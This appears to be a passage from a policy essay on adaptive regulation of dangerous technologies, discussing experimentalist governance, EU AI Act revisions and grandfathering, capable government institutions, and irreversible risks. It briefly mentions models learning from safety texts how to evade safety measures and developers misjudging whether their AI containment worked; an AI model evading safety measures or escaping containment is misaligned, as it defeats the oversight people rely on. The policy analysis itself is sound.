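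An evidence trigger is an advance agreement that a particular finding will bring a duty into force. For example, a developer might promise to secure a model's weights if a test shows that the model could help a novice make a pathogen. Agreement is easier before anyone knows whose model will fail the test. But if the developer is responsible for running the test and declaring the result, it can avoid the duty by not running the test.

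The political economist Charles Sabel and the political scientist Jonathan Zeitlin describe an arrangement they call "experimentalist governance", based largely on studies of the EU. A central body and local units agree on broad goals and on ways to measure progress. The local units choose their own methods, but in return they must regularly report their results and explain them to others who tried something different. The central body and the units then use the comparison to revise the goals, metrics and procedures. Under EU water law, for example, national governments share the goal of getting rivers and lakes into good condition, choose many of their own measures, and compare their methods.

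Experimentalist governance combines the local knowledge that Hayek and Scott valued with a way to spread it. Whether it can work for dangerous technologies depends on what the units compare. Suppose 500 laboratories use one containment method for a year and 500 use another. If 4 per cent of the first group and 8 per cent of the second have a near miss, the regulator sees about 20 and 40 cases, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But if the chances of an actual escape are 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, the regulator should expect an average of about half an escape in the first group and one in the second, too few to show which method is safer. Experimentalist governance of rare disasters therefore needs honest reporting of near misses. It also needs minimum standards, because a laboratory that tries a careless method puts everyone else at risk.

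### One rule through a change in technology

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans a short list of AI practices that violate fundamental rights. The list is a tool for preventing serious abuses, and the Act requires officials to keep it under review.

The original list did not mention apps that turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images without their consent. These apps spread widely, and legislators added a ban in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The ban also covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material, and took effect on 2 December 2026.

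The new ban prohibits companies from selling a system intended to make such images. It also prohibits them from selling a general image generator without reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. As filters improve, companies will have to improve theirs, even if nobody amends the law.

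Suppose the best image generators become open-weight models. Companies could then no longer watch for misuse or close an offender's account. The function and the legal test can stay the same, because the regulation takes account of how a company releases its system. But the safeguards would have to be ones the company can apply before release, such as removing intimate pictures from the training data. If a user retrained the model to get around these safeguards, the ban on using AI for this purpose would still apply, but the authorities would have to find the user.

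The rule would still apply after this change, but enforcement would be weaker. Legislators could write it this way partly because they had already seen how the apps worked, and by then the apps had hurt many people.

### The case for capable governments

Caleb Watney, head of public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that a government's general competence matters more than any particular design. He doubts that anyone can write a master plan for AI, because even experts keep changing their minds. Two or three years ago, he writes, AI safety researchers generally agreed that models should learn from texts about AI safety. Many now think the opposite, because models could learn from the same texts how to evade safety measures.

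Watney would rather build institutions that can learn and act under many conditions. They need legal authority, flexible funding, technical staff and good judgement. He suggests a body that investigates AI accidents and near misses as American officials investigate plane crashes, and a reserve of engineers who can move quickly between companies and government. He also wants detailed proposals ready, since major laws often pass in a rush after a shock. The United States created NASA within a year of the launch of Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, and wrote most of its current biosecurity rules soon after the anthrax attacks of 2001.

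This is close to first-principles design, because money, authority and skilled staff help with almost any technology. It may be the safest investment for a government that does not know what is coming. But the government still has to choose its tools, including which skills to hire, because engineers who understand AI models can't inspect a plutonium store. Competent governments can also fail to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union both had plenty of able officials in 1946, but they could not agree on how to control the bomb. A capable government can also do more damage if it abuses its power, which is one reason Watney wants Congress to have more capacity to oversee the executive.

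### Revision in the wrong hands

Every revision gives people who dislike a rule another chance to weaken it. Companies that profit from a technology have a strong reason to send lobbyists each time, while the people it might harm are scattered and may not know they are at risk. Rabitz cites Kamminga's finding that core elements of the nuclear safety conventions followed the industry's preferences. Parson describes a similar argument by Donald Ludwig and his colleagues that political pressure leads fisheries officials to resolve scientific doubts in favour of catching more fish. If each review of a rule has a 10 per cent chance of weakening it and no chance of strengthening it, the rule has about a 65 per cent chance of being weaker after ten reviews.

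A legislature could make the rule easier to tighten than to loosen, perhaps by requiring an independent study before any relaxation. But relaxing a rule is sometimes correct, as it was with the recombinant DNA guidelines. A rule that could only be tightened would have kept unnecessary precautions in place.

Revision can also be too slow. Suppose that the computing power needed for a given AI ability halves every year, and an agency takes 18 months to turn its data into a new threshold. The threshold is about 2.8 times too high on the day it takes effect. If the agency updates it every three years, it is nearly 23 times too high just before each update takes effect. The agency could reduce the error by lowering the threshold automatically at the expected rate and using the reviews to correct that rate. Watney concedes that AI may not leave time for a decade of trial and error, and hopes that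 governments can learn the same lessons in a few years.

### Learning or retreat in Brussels?

The EU's recent changes to its AI Act show how hard it can be to tell useful revision from surrender. The Act places detailed duties on "high-risk" AI, such as systems that employers use to choose staff or that control safety equipment. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and many of the national authorities that were supposed to supervise those companies were not set up on time.

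The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, would start the duties for high-risk AI systems after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real world testing*, the duties would begin 6 months after that decision for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 12 months after it for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Even without a decision, they would begin by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

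The EU's data protection authorities worried that a movable deadline would leave people unsure of the law, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council dropped the trigger and made the two final dates fixed deadlines. Even this postponement took the EU about eight months to enact, and it came into force six days before the original deadline.

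This can reasonably be called learning. Officials had discovered that companies could not sensibly comply without standards, so they changed the date but kept most of the duties. They also strengthened the AI Act by banning the nude-image apps. The Commission estimated that its proposal for the Act could save businesses, authorities and the public between €297 million and €433 million.

Critics can point out that officials learned this about their own preparations and not about the risks of AI, which continued while they caught up. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, on the grounds that there were no alternatives worth comparing, but the data protection authorities suggested one, which was to keep the original date for certain duties, such as transparency, as AZOP's *EDPB* reports. Legislators also moved AI in machinery from the main regime to the law on machines. AI Law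 Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes this to lobbying by the German chancellor, though a wiki is weak evidence for that. The Commission still has to add equivalent requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

The exemption for systems already on the market is a stronger reason to call the change a retreat. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The delay is 16 months for systems that are high-risk because of their use, so if companies launched 50 such systems a month, 800 more would be exempt. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make their systems safer. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* warns regulators to plan for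 such reactions.

On balance, moving the deadline was a reasonable correction, but combining it with this exemption was a mistake because it gives a temporary delay lasting effects. Legislators could have postponed the duties and still required every system to meet them by a later date. The fixed dates are also a new guess about when the standards will be ready. If the standards are late again in 2027, legislators will face the same choice with more exempt systems on the market.

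### Mistakes that nobody can undo

All of these methods assume that people will survive their mistakes and can correct them. Parson notes that letting regulation lag behind technology and then catch up works only if people can recover from the harm done in the meantime. If each round of trial and error has a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of a disaster within ten rounds is nearly 10 per cent, and nothing people learn afterwards can undo it.

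For extreme risks, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends specifying what the disaster would be, then using scenarios to plan for it. Parson would go further and let regulators restrict some research in advance. Fears of this kind led biologists to pause certain recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, and led the US government in 2014 to suspend funding for experiments that might make dangerous viruses spread more easily. Physicists also had to consider whether new particle accelerators on Long Island and near Geneva might set off a reaction that destroyed the Earth. They concluded that the machines were safe, and no such reaction occurred when they switched them on. Parson admits that the assessment may have been sound or everyone may have been lucky.

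A legislature can require permission before any irreversible step and keep the rest of its rules open to revision. It can write that requirement without knowing about a particular technology, but officials need to know a good deal about the technology to apply it. Publishing a model's weights is clearly irreversible, and so is releasing an insect engineered to spread its genes through a wild population. Training a more capable model is harder to classify. The developer can delete the model if it never leaves the developer's computers, so whether training is reversible depends on whether containment works, and in 2026 several developers were wrong about whether their containment worked.
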